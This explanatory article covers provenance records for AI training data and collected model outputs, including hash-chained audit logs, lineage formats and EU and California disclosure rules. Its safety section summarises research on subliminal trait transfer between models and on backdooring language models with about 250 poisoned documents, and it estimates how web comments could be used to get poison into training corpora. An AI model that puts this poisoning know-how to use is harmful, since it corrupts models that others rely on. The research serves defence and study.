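# Provenance records for AI training data and collected model outputs

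## Training data, model outputs and why their origin matters

A provenance record for a language model documents where its training data came from, how the developer obtained it and on what terms. The term also covers records of responses from one company's model that are used to train another model. Developers of the largest models publish little about either kind of data. Some proposals would have them publish a short summary of sources, others would give an auditor access to detailed files, and others rely on cryptographic proofs that do not require trust in the developer. Some people think the logs and contracts of the companies serving the models are sufficient.

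### What goes into a model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts in stages. The Olmo 3 family of models gives the best public view of those stages, since the Allen Institute for AI releases the training data along with the weights. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the family, divides training into pretraining (with two shorter stages after it), supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

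During pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. Each error slightly changes the model's weights. Nearly all of this text comes from the web. FineWeb, a cleaned public collection of web pages, holds up to 15 trillion tokens, or 44 terabytes, according to *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the origins of training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web, supplies 97% of the documents available to Dolma 3, the corpus used to train Olmo 3, while Wikipedia supplies 0.067%. Because there is too much text for people to read, developers use rules and small classifiers to select which pages to keep.

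Supervised fine-tuning uses a much smaller set of prompts paired with good answers. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), whose experiments reuse the openly documented Olmo 3 recipe, uses 2.1 million of these examples, followed by 150 thousand preference pairs, each with an accepted and a rejected answer to the same prompt. About one in seven of the fine-tuning examples (302,406) come from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, so they started as exchanges with another company's product.

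In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies only prompts and a way of scoring answers, and the model writes the answers during the run. In *WildTrace* (2026), a study of methods for detecting training data, the Olmo model produced eight answers to each prompt, and the training method compared each answer's score with the others in its group. When all eight scored the same, the model learned nothing from that prompt, so the researchers recorded which prompts had contributed. A list of prompt files would overstate what trained such a model and would also leave out the answers it wrote.

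Models now take part in all of these stages. They write training examples, filter pretraining corpora, label preferences and judge outputs, as Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) note in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. "Synthetic data" here means training data that a model wrote, rewrote or labelled.

### What comes out, and distillation

A model's provider is the company that serves it to others through an app or a programming interface. The provider usually keeps a serving log of requests, accounts and responses, and the customer keeps the responses. Output collection means gathering responses for training or evaluation, whether the provider, a customer or a reseller does it.

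Distillation is training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the original form, which Google researchers published in 2015, the student is trained on the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives probability $p(y|x)$ to each possible next token $y$ after a text $x$, and the student gives it $q(y|x)$, training reduces the quantity $-\sum_y p(y|x)\log q(y|x)$, which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. A customer of a commercial model typically sees only the finished text, which amounts to a series of samples from $p$. Training the student to make those samples more likely moves it towards the same target on average, but with more noise. Toner (2026) explains in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that distillation is now usually used to make synthetic data, with a developer prompting one model for outputs and training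 a different model on them. Distillation replaces or supplements part of the training data and cannot copy a model whole.

Much distillation is routine. Google distils its fast Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, and academics distil commercial models in their research, which Toner describes as largely accepted so long as nobody is building a commercial competitor. Providers' terms of service usually forbid distilling their models to build competing ones, which is why OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all treated the large-scale collection they attributed to Chinese firms as a breach of contract.

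Origin matters under terms that restrict the use of model outputs for two reasons. First, whether a use is allowed depends on its purpose, so the same paragraph of output may be acceptable in a research dataset but a breach in a rival's training run, and the text alone doesn't show which applies. Second, the contract binds the account holder, and a developer who later downloads the same text from a public dataset may never have agreed to it.

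### Provenance, lineage and audit trails

Writers on the subject often confuse provenance, lineage and audit trails. The provenance of a recipe taken from a cooking site is the address of the page, the date a crawler copied it, and the site's terms on that date. If the developer then filters the crawl, has a model rewrite the recipe as a question and answer, and puts the result in a fine-tuning set, the lineage is the chain from page to crawl to rewritten example to trained model. An audit trail records the same events in chronological order and is protected against later change, so that an outsider can reconstruct what the developer did.

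The protection usually relies on hashes. A hash function takes data of any length and returns a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common one, returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, while changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

To protect a log, the keeper puts into each new entry the hash of the entry before it. If someone later alters entry 40, its hash no longer matches the value stored in entry 41. Repairing entry 41 breaks entry 42, and so on to the end. The keeper can of course rewrite the whole log from entry 40 onwards, so the scheme only helps if somebody outside already holds a recent hash. A hash lodged in this way at a given date is a commitment, which binds its author to the data without revealing them. (Short or guessable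 data need a secret random string mixed in first, or an outsider could simply hash likely candidates and compare.)

A log of hashes has one entry for each document in the dataset, so checking a single document could mean handling the whole list. A Merkle tree avoids this. Suppose the dataset has four documents, A, B, C and D, and H is the hash function.

1. The developer hashes each document, which gives H(A), H(B), H(C) and H(D).
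2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair: P = H(H(A), H(B)) and Q = H(H(C), H(D)).
3. It hashes those two results together: R = H(P, Q). R is the root, and the developer publishes only R.

To show that C is in the set, the developer hands over C, H(D) and P. The checker hashes C, combines the result with H(D) to get Q, combines P with Q, and compares the answer with the published root R. If they match, C was in the set when the developer published R, and the checker has seen nothing of A, B or D except hashes. Each doubling of the dataset adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a billion documents needs about 30 hashes, or roughly a kilobyte.

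The tree cannot show that the developer used only these four documents, or that the label on C, such as "licensed from a publisher", was true when someone typed it.

### Rights, contracts and accountability

The most obvious reason to keep records is that other people have claims on the data. An author may hold copyright, a user may have agreed to only some uses of a conversation, and a dataset's licence may forbid commercial use. As Hohensinner and colleagues stress, the weights contain no link back to the documents once training is over, so whatever the developer failed to record is hard to recover. Synthetic data make this harder. A teacher model may have been trained on proprietary text by accident and pass some of it on to a student model. If the student's developer does not know the teacher's sources, they cannot fully trace the student's data either, which the survey describes as uncertainty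 growing to "a second layer".

Customers and regulators want records so they can check a developer's claims. A hospital buying a model may want to know whether patient data went into it, and a regulator may want to test a statement that the developer excluded certain sites. In her testimony, Toner separates disclosure to the public, to government and to a third-party auditor. Disclosure to an auditor can happen on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement. She most wants companies to share test results, the goals they train models towards, their safety reasoning, their internal use of AI and whistleblower reports, but she counts training datasets among the trade secrets. Legislators in the EU and California have nevertheless begun to require some disclosure of training data.

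In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, a standard set of questions about why and how a dataset was assembled and what others may do with it. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues followed in 2019 with model cards, short documents on a model's intended uses and test results. In 2023, the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of researchers, traced the licences of more than 1,800 public fine-tuning datasets and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70% of them. Its 2024 audit of 14,000 web domains found that sites were rapidly closing to AI crawlers. Over the same years, the leading labs disclosed less about their training data. In its 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI listed the model's data sources and the weight of each, but in its 2023 report on GPT-4 it withheld how it had built the dataset.

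### Safety: traits that pass through unrelated data

The safety case for records rests largely on two findings about how small amounts of data, or data that looks harmless, can affect a model. Cloud and colleagues described the first, subliminal learning, in 2025. They gave a teacher model a hidden instruction to love owls and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a student model, built from the same base model, on the rest. The student never saw the instruction, but when asked for its favourite animal, it named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning, according to Hughes (2026) in the Live Science article *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*. The quotation in the title comes from a student whose training data contained no references to violence.

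Researchers disagree about how far this carries over to ordinary training. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on small open models. They found the effect under low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a less resource-intensive form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on whose size depends on its "rank". The effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights, and it generally faded when the system prompt (the standing instruction placed before a conversation) differed between training and testing. They concluded that the channel was fragile.

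Feng and colleagues attributed part of the pattern across ranks to badly chosen learning rates. When they tuned the rate separately for each set-up and trained on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a student with a rank-1 add-on named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% under full fine-tuning. Penalties that hold the weights close to their starting point also strengthened the transfer, so the effect is not peculiar to LoRA. Adding more distinct examples strengthened it too. Full fine-tuning needed orders of magnitude more data before the trait appeared, which offers little protection to a developer who has that much. The experiments used single-teacher datasets and mostly tested harmless preferences, and transfer is much weaker when teacher and student come from different base models. None of them shows what happens when such data make up a small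 part of a frontier lab's training mixture.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026) observe in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that standard auditing of the inputs would miss the signal, although they report early signs that a model's gradients (the weight changes that the data would cause) might expose it. A lineage record would distinguish the owl numbers from harmless ones, but only if it were fairly detailed. The biased teacher and an unbiased one can be the same model under different instructions, so a record giving only the teacher's name would be identical for both datasets.

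### Safety: a few hundred poisoned documents

The second finding concerns deliberate tampering. Researchers had assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of a training corpus, which for a very large model means an impractical amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by pretraining 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (individual weights). The training data grew with model size, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens in the standard runs. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each run, each containing a snippet of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The aim was to create a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the trigger does. In this case, the model would write normally until the phrase appeared in its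 input, then produce nonsense.

One hundred poisoned documents failed to create a backdoor, but 250 created one in models of every size tested, even though the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

Souly and colleagues' first backdoor made the model produce gibberish on command, which is a crude behaviour, and they did not test whether it survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean data slowly weakened a second backdoor, which switched the model from English to German. The number of poisoned examples needed is not fixed, and the amount of clean data also matters, with more of it sometimes helping the attacker. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Qwen3-8B learned to answer "Michael"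 in German from 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones, but not from 400. Training on 5,000 poisoned examples with no clean data produced the behaviour 0% of the time.

Getting 250 documents into a corpus looks feasible. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that a comment posted on a random web page ends up in training data by multiplying three measured rates: 3.4% of pages had a comment system, text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters. That gives a chance of about 0.13%, so an attacker would need to try roughly 190,000 pages, which automated posting could do. They simulated the injections rather than attacking live sites. In their own small models, poison that favoured one brand over another kept about 40% of its effect after fine-tuning at 65 million parameters, and under 15% at 709 million.

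A summary of sources would not reveal such an attack, because every poisoned page would fall under the entry "web crawl". An auditor who checked one document in a thousand at random would miss all 250 poisoned pages about 78% of the time. A record of each document would not flag the poison either, but once someone had found one bad page, the developer could use the record to look up others from the same site or week and work out which models had trained on them.

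## What a full record would contain

Suppose a lab buys 50,000 coding conversations from a data vendor, each consisting of a programmer's question and an answer. Human contractors wrote 38,000 of the answers, and Orrin-4, another company's model, wrote the other 12,000. The lab's own model rewrites all 50,000 conversations in a uniform style. The lab then filters the results and fine-tunes a new model on the remaining 31,000. Eight months after the purchase, a court rules that the vendor had no right to sell any of the conversations. The lab now has to find every file, dataset and model that contains them or was made from them, which is possible only if somebody recorded the necessary information at the time.

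### The fields

The record needs five kinds of entry. In the table, D1 is the set of conversations the lab bought, D2 is the set after the lab's model rewrote it, and D3 is the set after filtering.

| Kind of entry | Fields | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Origin; date; method of collection; seller; owner; licence; restrictions; hash of the files | D1: 50,000 conversations, bought on 3 March; the vendor names itself as owner; licensed for model training, no resale |
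| Output collection | Model and version; account or vendor; terms in force; prompts and settings; date; purpose | 12,000 rows of D1: Orrin-4, January version; the vendor's business account; terms not supplied; collected for sale as training data |
| Transformation | Input and output datasets; operation; code version; models used and their instructions; which input row each output row came from | D1 to D2: the lab's model rewrites 50,000 rows. D2 to D3: deduplication drops 6,500 rows and a quality filter drops 12,500, leaving 31,000 |
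| Training run | Starting model; dataset versions; mixture weights; order; settings; checkpoints | Run R1, begun on 22 June: D3 supplies 31,000 of 620,000 examples, all after step 4,000; a checkpoint every 2,000 steps up to 8,000 |
| Decision | Who decided; date; what the decision covers; reason; conditions and expiry; exceptions; deletions | The data lead approves D1. A lawyer accepts the vendor's written warranty in place of the missing Orrin-4 terms, until 3 June |

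The source entry has a date and a hash because data change after someone copies them. Hohensinner and colleagues point out that people edit datasets and that earlier versions may become inaccessible, so a web address alone can lead an auditor to text the model never trained on. The hash at least lets the lab show that the file it holds today is the one it bought.

Seller and owner are separate fields because they are often different companies. Montgomery (2024), in *How IBM is gaining operational efficiency through enhanced data provenance transparency*, warns that third parties can republish data as if it were their own, and that aggregators often leave out how they collected it. The vendor in the example entered its own name in both fields. If the lab had also required the vendor to state how it collected the data, the vendor would have had to produce its contracts with the people who wrote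 the answers.

Output collection is the hardest entry to fill in because the lab never sent a request to Orrin-4 and knows only what the vendor told it. The entry needs the model's version as well as its name, since providers update models without renaming them. It needs the system prompt because the owl experiment depended on a hidden instruction. It also needs the purpose and the terms in force on the day of collection, which together determine whether the use was allowed.

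The provider could sign its outputs so that the lab doesn't have to rely on the vendor's word. An April 2026 post on the Data Leverage blog proposes four linked attestations for the AI supply chain: that a person contributed data to a training set, that an evaluator reviewed a model, that an output came from a stated model, and that someone used a model to make a product. Under this scheme, the company behind Orrin-4 would sign each of the 12,000 answers, and the vendor would pass the signatures on. A signature covers the exact text, so it no longer matches once the lab's model rewrites the answer. The lab would have to keep the original conversation and link the rewritten row to it. According to the post, companies don't do this already because attestation adds costs.

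Transformation entries should link individual rows as well as whole datasets. Suppose that 7,600 of the 31,000 rows in D3 descend from answers by Orrin-4 and the other 23,400 from answers by people. If the lab knows only that D3 came from D2 and D2 from D1, it can't tell which rows descend from Orrin-4's answers.

A full record would also list the copies dropped during deduplication. When the lab finds two nearly identical conversations, it keeps only one, and it may keep the vendor's copy and drop one from a properly licensed source. The list would let the lab put the licensed copy back later.

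These entries should also include the models that rewrite and filter the data. The rewriting model has its own training data, which raises the question of how far back the record must go. Suppose the lab's staff graded 2,000 conversations from D1 by hand and trained the quality filter, a small classifier called K, on the grades. K's history then starts with the vendor, even though nobody at the lab would think of K as a dataset.

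The entry for a training run would list the datasets along with their mixture weights and order, both of which affect the result. Mixture weights set how often the model trains on each dataset, so 31,000 rows repeated four times matter more than the same rows used once. The order determines which checkpoints (saved copies of the model) came before a given dataset and which came after. For reinforcement learning, the entry would also have to include the model's answers and their scores, since no dataset contains them beforehand.

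### How a log would capture the entries

Labs are unlikely to fill in such a record by hand for every job they run. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes attaching record-keeping to the tools developers already use. It argues that datasheets and model cards describe a system at one moment, while the software that tracks training runs captures settings and scores but often omits who approved a change and why. In one of its hypothetical examples, a bank's chatbot steers a customer to an unsuitable mortgage, and the bank has to piece together which model was live, and who had approved it, from experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

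Their design has three layers, called capture, store and use. In the capture layer, small pieces of code called emitters sit inside existing software and record events as they happen. A training program emits an event when fine-tuning starts, at each evaluation and whenever it saves a checkpoint. Deployment tools emit one when a model goes live or its settings change, and the serving software emits one for each request and response.

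People add the decisions to the record. An approval, such as the data lead's sign-off in the example, authorises a dataset, a model or a wider release. A risk waiver, such as the lawyer's exception, allows a departure from the normal rules, limited in time or scope. An attestation, such as the vendor's warranty, is a statement about something like licensing or the completeness of a test. Each entry includes its owner, the reason, the datasets or models it covers, any constraints and the supporting documents.

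Every event uses the same short set of fields. The event that registers D3 might look like this (all the values are invented):

```json
{
  "event_id": "e-0412",
  "timestamp": "2025-04-14T14:02:00Z",
  "system": "data-pipeline",
  "actor": "filter-job-88",
  "event_type": "DatasetRegistered",
  "model_id": null,
  "dataset_id": "D3",
  "deployment_id": null,
  "details": {"rows": 31000, "parent": "D2", "classifier": "K"},
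  "prev_hash": "9f3c...",
  "curr_hash": "41ab..."
}
```

The record has a field for one dataset identifier but none for the dataset it was derived from. The search for tainted data depends on the link from D3 to D2, but developers have to put that link in "details", where they can write anything. If one team writes "parent" and another writes "derived_from", a search for the first word misses the second team's datasets.

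Ojewale and colleagues' design offers a remedy by letting each sector add a "profile" of required fields and rules to the common core. A profile for training data could make the parent field compulsory. It could also enforce the order of events, as in their example of a rule that no deployment may finish without an approval that covers it. A similar rule for training would have stopped run R1, which began on 22 June, 19 days after the lawyer's waiver ran out.

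The storage layer keeps events in an append-only log, chained by hashes. A company could keep the log in a database that blocks changes, or keep it in ordinary files and register the latest hash with an outside timestamping service. If several companies contribute, a neutral party could run a shared ledger, and each contributor can sign its own entries.

Companies that won't show each other their logs can exchange signed pointers. Each pointer gives the location and identifier of a log entry, a few fields that are safe to share, and the hashes of the relevant files. The vendor could have given the lab a signed pointer to an entry in its log of requests to Orrin-4. An auditor could later ask the vendor for the entry and check that it matched the pointer.

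The third layer lets readers with permission check the chain of hashes, filter events by dataset, model or deployment, compare two versions of a model, and export a selection as evidence. The log can also record these exports to show who looked at what. Which outsiders should get permission is a separate question, and the design works the same way for employees and regulators.

Ojewale and colleagues built part of this as an open-source Python library. It includes:

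- an add-on for a widely used training program, which logs the settings and results of each run;
- a function that registers a dataset with its version, origin, number of rows and a summary of its preprocessing;
- a component for web services that logs hashes of requests and responses;
- a command-line tool through which managers enter approvals, waivers and attestations;
- a checker that recomputes the hashes and reports the first entry that fails to match.

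The library has no ready-made emitter for rewriting or filtering. The lab in the example would have to log both steps through the library's general-purpose logger or fit them into the preprocessing summary. The library also doesn't address confidentiality, so anyone who puts sensitive details in the log must add encryption and access controls.

Ojewale and colleagues claim "modest overhead" but report no measurements of time or storage, and the sample log in the repository is a small example. They did not try the library on a large training run or give it to auditors. They leave studies of how developers, auditors and regulators would use such logs to future work, and acknowledge that continuous operation could produce millions of records. The library is good evidence that a developer can add this kind of logging to a fine-tuning script with a few lines of code, but it is an open question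 whether it would work reliably in a frontier lab's data pipeline.

Ojewale and colleagues claim too much when they write that an auditor who replays the chain can confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log. If the keeper of a 1,000-entry log deletes the last 100 entries, the remaining 900 still match one another, and only an outsider's copy of the hash of the original last entry would expose the deletion. The full design allows for such a copy, but the library as described keeps a single file whose first entry starts from a fixed value.

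A complete log would still not explain a model's behaviour. If the lab's new model starts writing insecure code, the log can show that D3 entered the run before the problem appeared. To find out whether D3 caused it, the lab would have to train again without D3 or investigate some other way. Ojewale and colleagues state that their trails give a sequence of events, not a causal explanation.

### Existing formats for data, lineage and components

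A lab would need a common format to exchange these records with vendors and customers. Several exist, each from a different field.

Nineteen members of the Data & Trust Alliance, a non-profit consortium of large companies, drew up a standard description for datasets. The Alliance's *Data Provenance Standards* (2023) proposed eight areas of metadata (information about a dataset, as opposed to its contents) and a unique identifier for each dataset's record. Bobbit's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* lists the current eight as source, lineage, legal rights, privacy and protection, recency, data type, intended use and restrictions. Bobbit co-chairs the committee that is turning the scheme into an open standard at OASIS, a body that publishes technical standards. OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) opened a draft dated 7 May for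 public review until 12 June.

Of the formats compared here, this one covers the source entry best. It records the issuer, the method, the dates, the licence and where the data are processed and stored. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of an independent demonstration project, the first full version has 22 fields: eight on where the data came from, six on how they were created and eight on how others may use them.

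IBM compared an early version of the Data & Trust Alliance's provenance standards with its own requirements for pretraining, fine-tuning, evaluation and synthetic data, and suggested changes. IBM's *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024) explains that the draft included a question about whether a dataset was anonymised, which a developer can answer only by knowing the legal definition in each country. IBM suggested recording the name of the tool used to protect privacy instead. It also asked the Alliance to make intended use compulsory, so that a reviewer could check it against the licence.

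The standard describes datasets, which makes it hard to apply to the example. According to OASIS's *Call for Participation*, the committee aims to tag data down to the level of databases, tables and columns. The 12,000 answers from Orrin-4 are rows scattered through a table of 50,000. The lab could split D1 into two datasets with a record for each, but it would have to split again for every new distinction, such as a contractor who withdraws consent. None of the baseline fields that Bobbit lists covers the account behind a set of model outputs, the prompts or the provider's terms. The fields also omit mixture weights, checkpoints and the approvals inside the company that bought the data.

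PROV takes the opposite approach, with a detailed account of links and almost nothing on rights. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published it as a general model for the history of anything from a web page to a car. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines an entity as a thing with some fixed aspects, an activity as something that happens over time and acts on entities, and an agent as whoever bears some responsibility. The lab's rewriting step takes four lines in its notation:

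```
used(rewrite-1, D1)
used(rewrite-1, lab-model-v3)
wasGeneratedBy(D2, rewrite-1)
wasDerivedFrom(D2, D1)
```

The activity "rewrite-1" used the purchased conversations and the lab's model, it produced D2, and D2 derives from D1. The derivation does not follow automatically from the other statements. In W3C's example, a painter mixes a colour while making a picture but never puts it on the canvas. The painter used the colour, but the picture would not normally count as derived from it. For a derivation to hold, an activity must have used one entity and produced the other, and the first must also have influenced the second. W3C leaves it to whoever writes the record to decide whether it did.

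PROV can easily describe individual rows, because it allows collections whose members each have their own history. D1 can be a collection of 50,000 conversations, 12,000 of them linked to Orrin-4. PROV also has "bundles", which are named sets of provenance statements that can have their own author and date. The lab could keep the vendor's claims about Orrin-4 in one bundle and its own observations in another, so that a later reader would know the source of each statement.

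PROV lacks vocabulary specific to AI data. W3C's index of its types and relations has no term for a licence, a restriction on use, a hash or a mixture weight. Users can add their own attributes, but two labs that do so separately will probably choose different names.

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a product. Software companies use these lists to check quickly whether a program contains a library with a newly discovered flaw or a problematic licence. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the OWASP Foundation, and both now cover AI. SPDX 3.0 has fields for a dataset's collection and preprocessing methods, size, intended use and known biases, and a "trainedOn" relation between a model and a dataset. CycloneDX can list models and datasets as components and attach a model card.

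Such a list would suit a customer who asks whether the lab's released model contains D3. It describes a finished release, so it is much less useful for reconstructing how that release was produced. Neither format has a dedicated field for the account that collected a model's outputs, or for the share and order of each dataset in a run. A developer would have to add these as free text or custom properties.

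A lab could combine these formats, using the Alliance's fields to describe sources, PROV to link datasets, an event log to record decisions and a bill of materials to document each release. There would still be no standard way to record how model outputs were collected. The Alliance's method field could hold "generated by Orrin-4", but the lab would have to design the rest of the record itself.

### Finding everything to remove

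After the court's ruling, the lab has to search forwards from D1. Filtering the log for events with the dataset identifier "D1" finds the purchase, the approval and the waiver. It does not find D2 or D3, which have identifiers of their own. The search has to follow the links repeatedly:

$$S_0=\{D1\},\qquad S_{k+1}=S_k\cup\{\,y : y \text{ derives from some } x\in S_k\,\}$$

In words, the lab starts with D1 and adds everything that derives directly from it. It then adds everything that derives from those, and stops when a round adds nothing new. In the invented case, this takes five rounds:

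1. The first round adds D2, the 50,000 rewritten conversations, and K, the classifier that learned from 2,000 of the originals.
2. The second adds D3, the 31,000 conversations that survived filtering.
3. The third adds the checkpoints from steps 6,000 and 8,000 of run R1. The checkpoints from steps 2,000 and 4,000 stay out, because the run used D3 only after step 4,000.
4. The fourth adds the released model, which the lab made from the last checkpoint.
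5. The fifth adds the two products that run on the released model.

A sixth round finds nothing, so the search ends. If the released model had written training data for another model, the search would have continued to that model too.

The 19,000 conversations that the lab discarded are still in the results because they remain in D1 and D2. A list of the training data would not have included them, although the lab had no more right to store them than to train on them.

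Suppose the lab also used K to choose two million pages from a web crawl for a different dataset, D9. D9 contains none of the vendor's text, but the vendor's conversations influenced which pages K kept. The search returns D9 and every model trained on it if the lab recorded K's filtering as a derivation, but leaves D9 out if the lab recorded only that the filtering job used K.

A court might take either view, so the lab should store the two kinds of link separately and run both a narrow search that follows only derivations and a wide one that follows every use. Both searches depend on someone having logged K's training. That entry is the most likely to be missing, because developers tend to treat a small classifier as a tool.

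A narrower ruling would make the links between rows matter more. If the vendor had good title to the contractors' answers and had only broken the terms of Orrin-4, the lab would search from the 12,000 affected rows, find the 7,600 rows in D3 that descend from them, and keep the other 23,400. If the record linked only whole datasets, the lab would have to discard all 31,000 rows or find another way to identify the affected ones.

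Deleting the rows does not change a model that has already been trained on them. If the ruling also covers the models, the lab in the example can go back to the checkpoint from step 4,000, remove D3 from the mixture and repeat the second half of the run. Without a record of the data's order, it could not be sure that any checkpoint came before training on D3, and would have to start the fine-tuning again.

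Deletions need entries too. PROV's "invalidation" relation records when an entity stops being available for use. The entry should give the identifiers and hashes of the deleted rows but not their text, or the log would preserve what the court told the lab to destroy. The hashes let the lab recognise the same conversations if another vendor offers them later, but only if the text is identical.

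## Publishing a summary of training data

Supporters of public summaries want every developer to post a few pages that name the main sources of training data and describe the rest in general terms. They don't ask for row-level links, mixture weights or internal approvals, which the lab that bought the 50,000 conversations would be unlikely to publish. The EU and California both now require such a summary.

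### The case for a public account

Many people with a claim on training data don't know it. A photographer whose pictures went into a model has no contract with the developer and no reason to contact an auditor, so a confidential record of the training data does little for her. But she might find her website on a public list. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) argue that public summaries also help researchers, and that without them privacy watchdogs can't assess whether a model trained on sensitive data.

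Publishing a summary also benefits customers and competitors. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) says that a company building on someone else's model can use the summary to judge how diverse the data are and correct for gaps. It also says that disclosing distillation and the use of customers' data would make the market more transparent and competitive.

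Developers give up fairly little secrecy by publishing a summary, because they can name their main sources without revealing how they filtered them or how much of each they used. The duty to publish can also apply to every developer, since it needs no accredited auditors or new cryptography. Blankvoort and colleagues note that small research teams and open-source developers have already published good summaries, so well-funded labs should be able to do the same.

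If each developer also names the models that generated its synthetic data and links to their summaries, a reader can trace the lineage from one model to the next without access to any company's files. The Commission's template provides for this.

### What the EU requires

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires anyone who places a general-purpose AI model (one that can do a wide range of tasks) on the EU market to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content, using the Commission's template. The Act's exemption for open-source models does not cover this duty. The summary must include data from every stage of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning and alignment, but need not include documents that the finished model looks up while answering a question.

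The first part of the template identifies the provider, the model and any model it was built from. The provider also gives the latest date of data collection, the languages covered and the size of the data for each medium. For text, the provider selects one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. The largest dataset in the middle range could be 10,000 times the size of the smallest.

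The second part covers the sources.

| Source | What the provider must disclose | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each "large" dataset; a general description of the others | Names of smaller datasets |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has such licences, and for which media | The licensors and the works |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones, if publicly known; a general description of the others | Names of datasets that are not publicly known |
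| The provider's own crawling | Names, purposes and behaviour of its crawlers; dates; types of site; the top 10% of domains | The remaining domains; individual pages |
| User data | Whether it used conversations with its models or data from its other services, and which services | How much it used |
| Synthetic data | Names of the general-purpose models on the market that generated it; information about any other models | Prompts, accounts, dates and amounts |
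| Anything else, such as scanned books or answers written by contractors | A description in prose | Names and amounts |

A public dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data used for that medium. If a developer trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text, it would have to name any public dataset of more than 300 billion tokens. For crawled sites, the provider lists the top 10% of domains by amount of content scraped. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The Commission recommends but does not require that providers tell rights holders, on request, about sites not on the list.

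The domain list covers only what the provider crawled or had others crawl for it. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so the provider does not have to list its domains. A developer that relied on Common Crawl as heavily as Olmo 3's developer did could report almost all of its pretraining data in one line. Wikipedia's share would presumably fall far below the 3% threshold, so the developer would not have to name it.

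Providers must name any general-purpose model on the market that generated synthetic data for them, even if another company owns it. For other models, including unreleased ones, they must give some information, along with a general description of those models' training data if it is known and rights holders need it.

Whether a lab has to name the model that generated its data depends on how it got the data. The lab in the example would have to name Orrin-4 if it had hired the vendor to generate answers. But it bought an existing collection, which belongs under "other private datasets", where a general description mentioning synthetic data would be enough. Someone who trains on a public collection of another model's outputs reports the collection, not the model. The Commission also excludes the use of AI to "clean or enrich data", and it's debatable whether rewriting 50,000 conversations in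 a uniform style counts as either.

In the third part, the provider describes how it removed illegal content and respected opt-outs. EU copyright law lets companies copy lawfully accessible text for data mining unless the rights holder has opted out, for instance through robots.txt, a file that lists pages crawlers should not visit.

For models placed on the EU market since 2 August 2025, the summary is due by the day of release. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 and may leave gaps if they explain why the information is missing or too burdensome to recover. A provider that keeps training a released model must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data make a material difference. The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026.

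### California's AB 2013

California's Assembly Bill 2013, signed in September 2024, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems available to Californians, including those released since the start of 2022. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes the statute's demand for a "high-level summary of the datasets", which has to address twelve topics. They include:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, and how the datasets serve the system's purpose;
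- the number and types of data points, for which ranges are enough;
- whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed them;
- how the developer cleaned or modified the data;
- when it collected the data and when it first used them;
- whether it used synthetic data.

California goes further than the EU in requiring developers to disclose the sources or owners of their datasets, with no exemption for licensed data, and the date they first used the data. But it sets no size threshold for naming datasets and doesn't require a list of domains, so the level of detail depends on how a developer interprets "high-level". Developers only have to disclose whether they used synthetic data, so a company that distilled a rival's model could comply without naming that model.

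xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California's attorney general in late December 2025, arguing that the law destroys trade secrets. According to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the company relied on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, which among other things protect speech, property and due process. It asked the court to suspend the law while the case proceeded. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026 because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports. He did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

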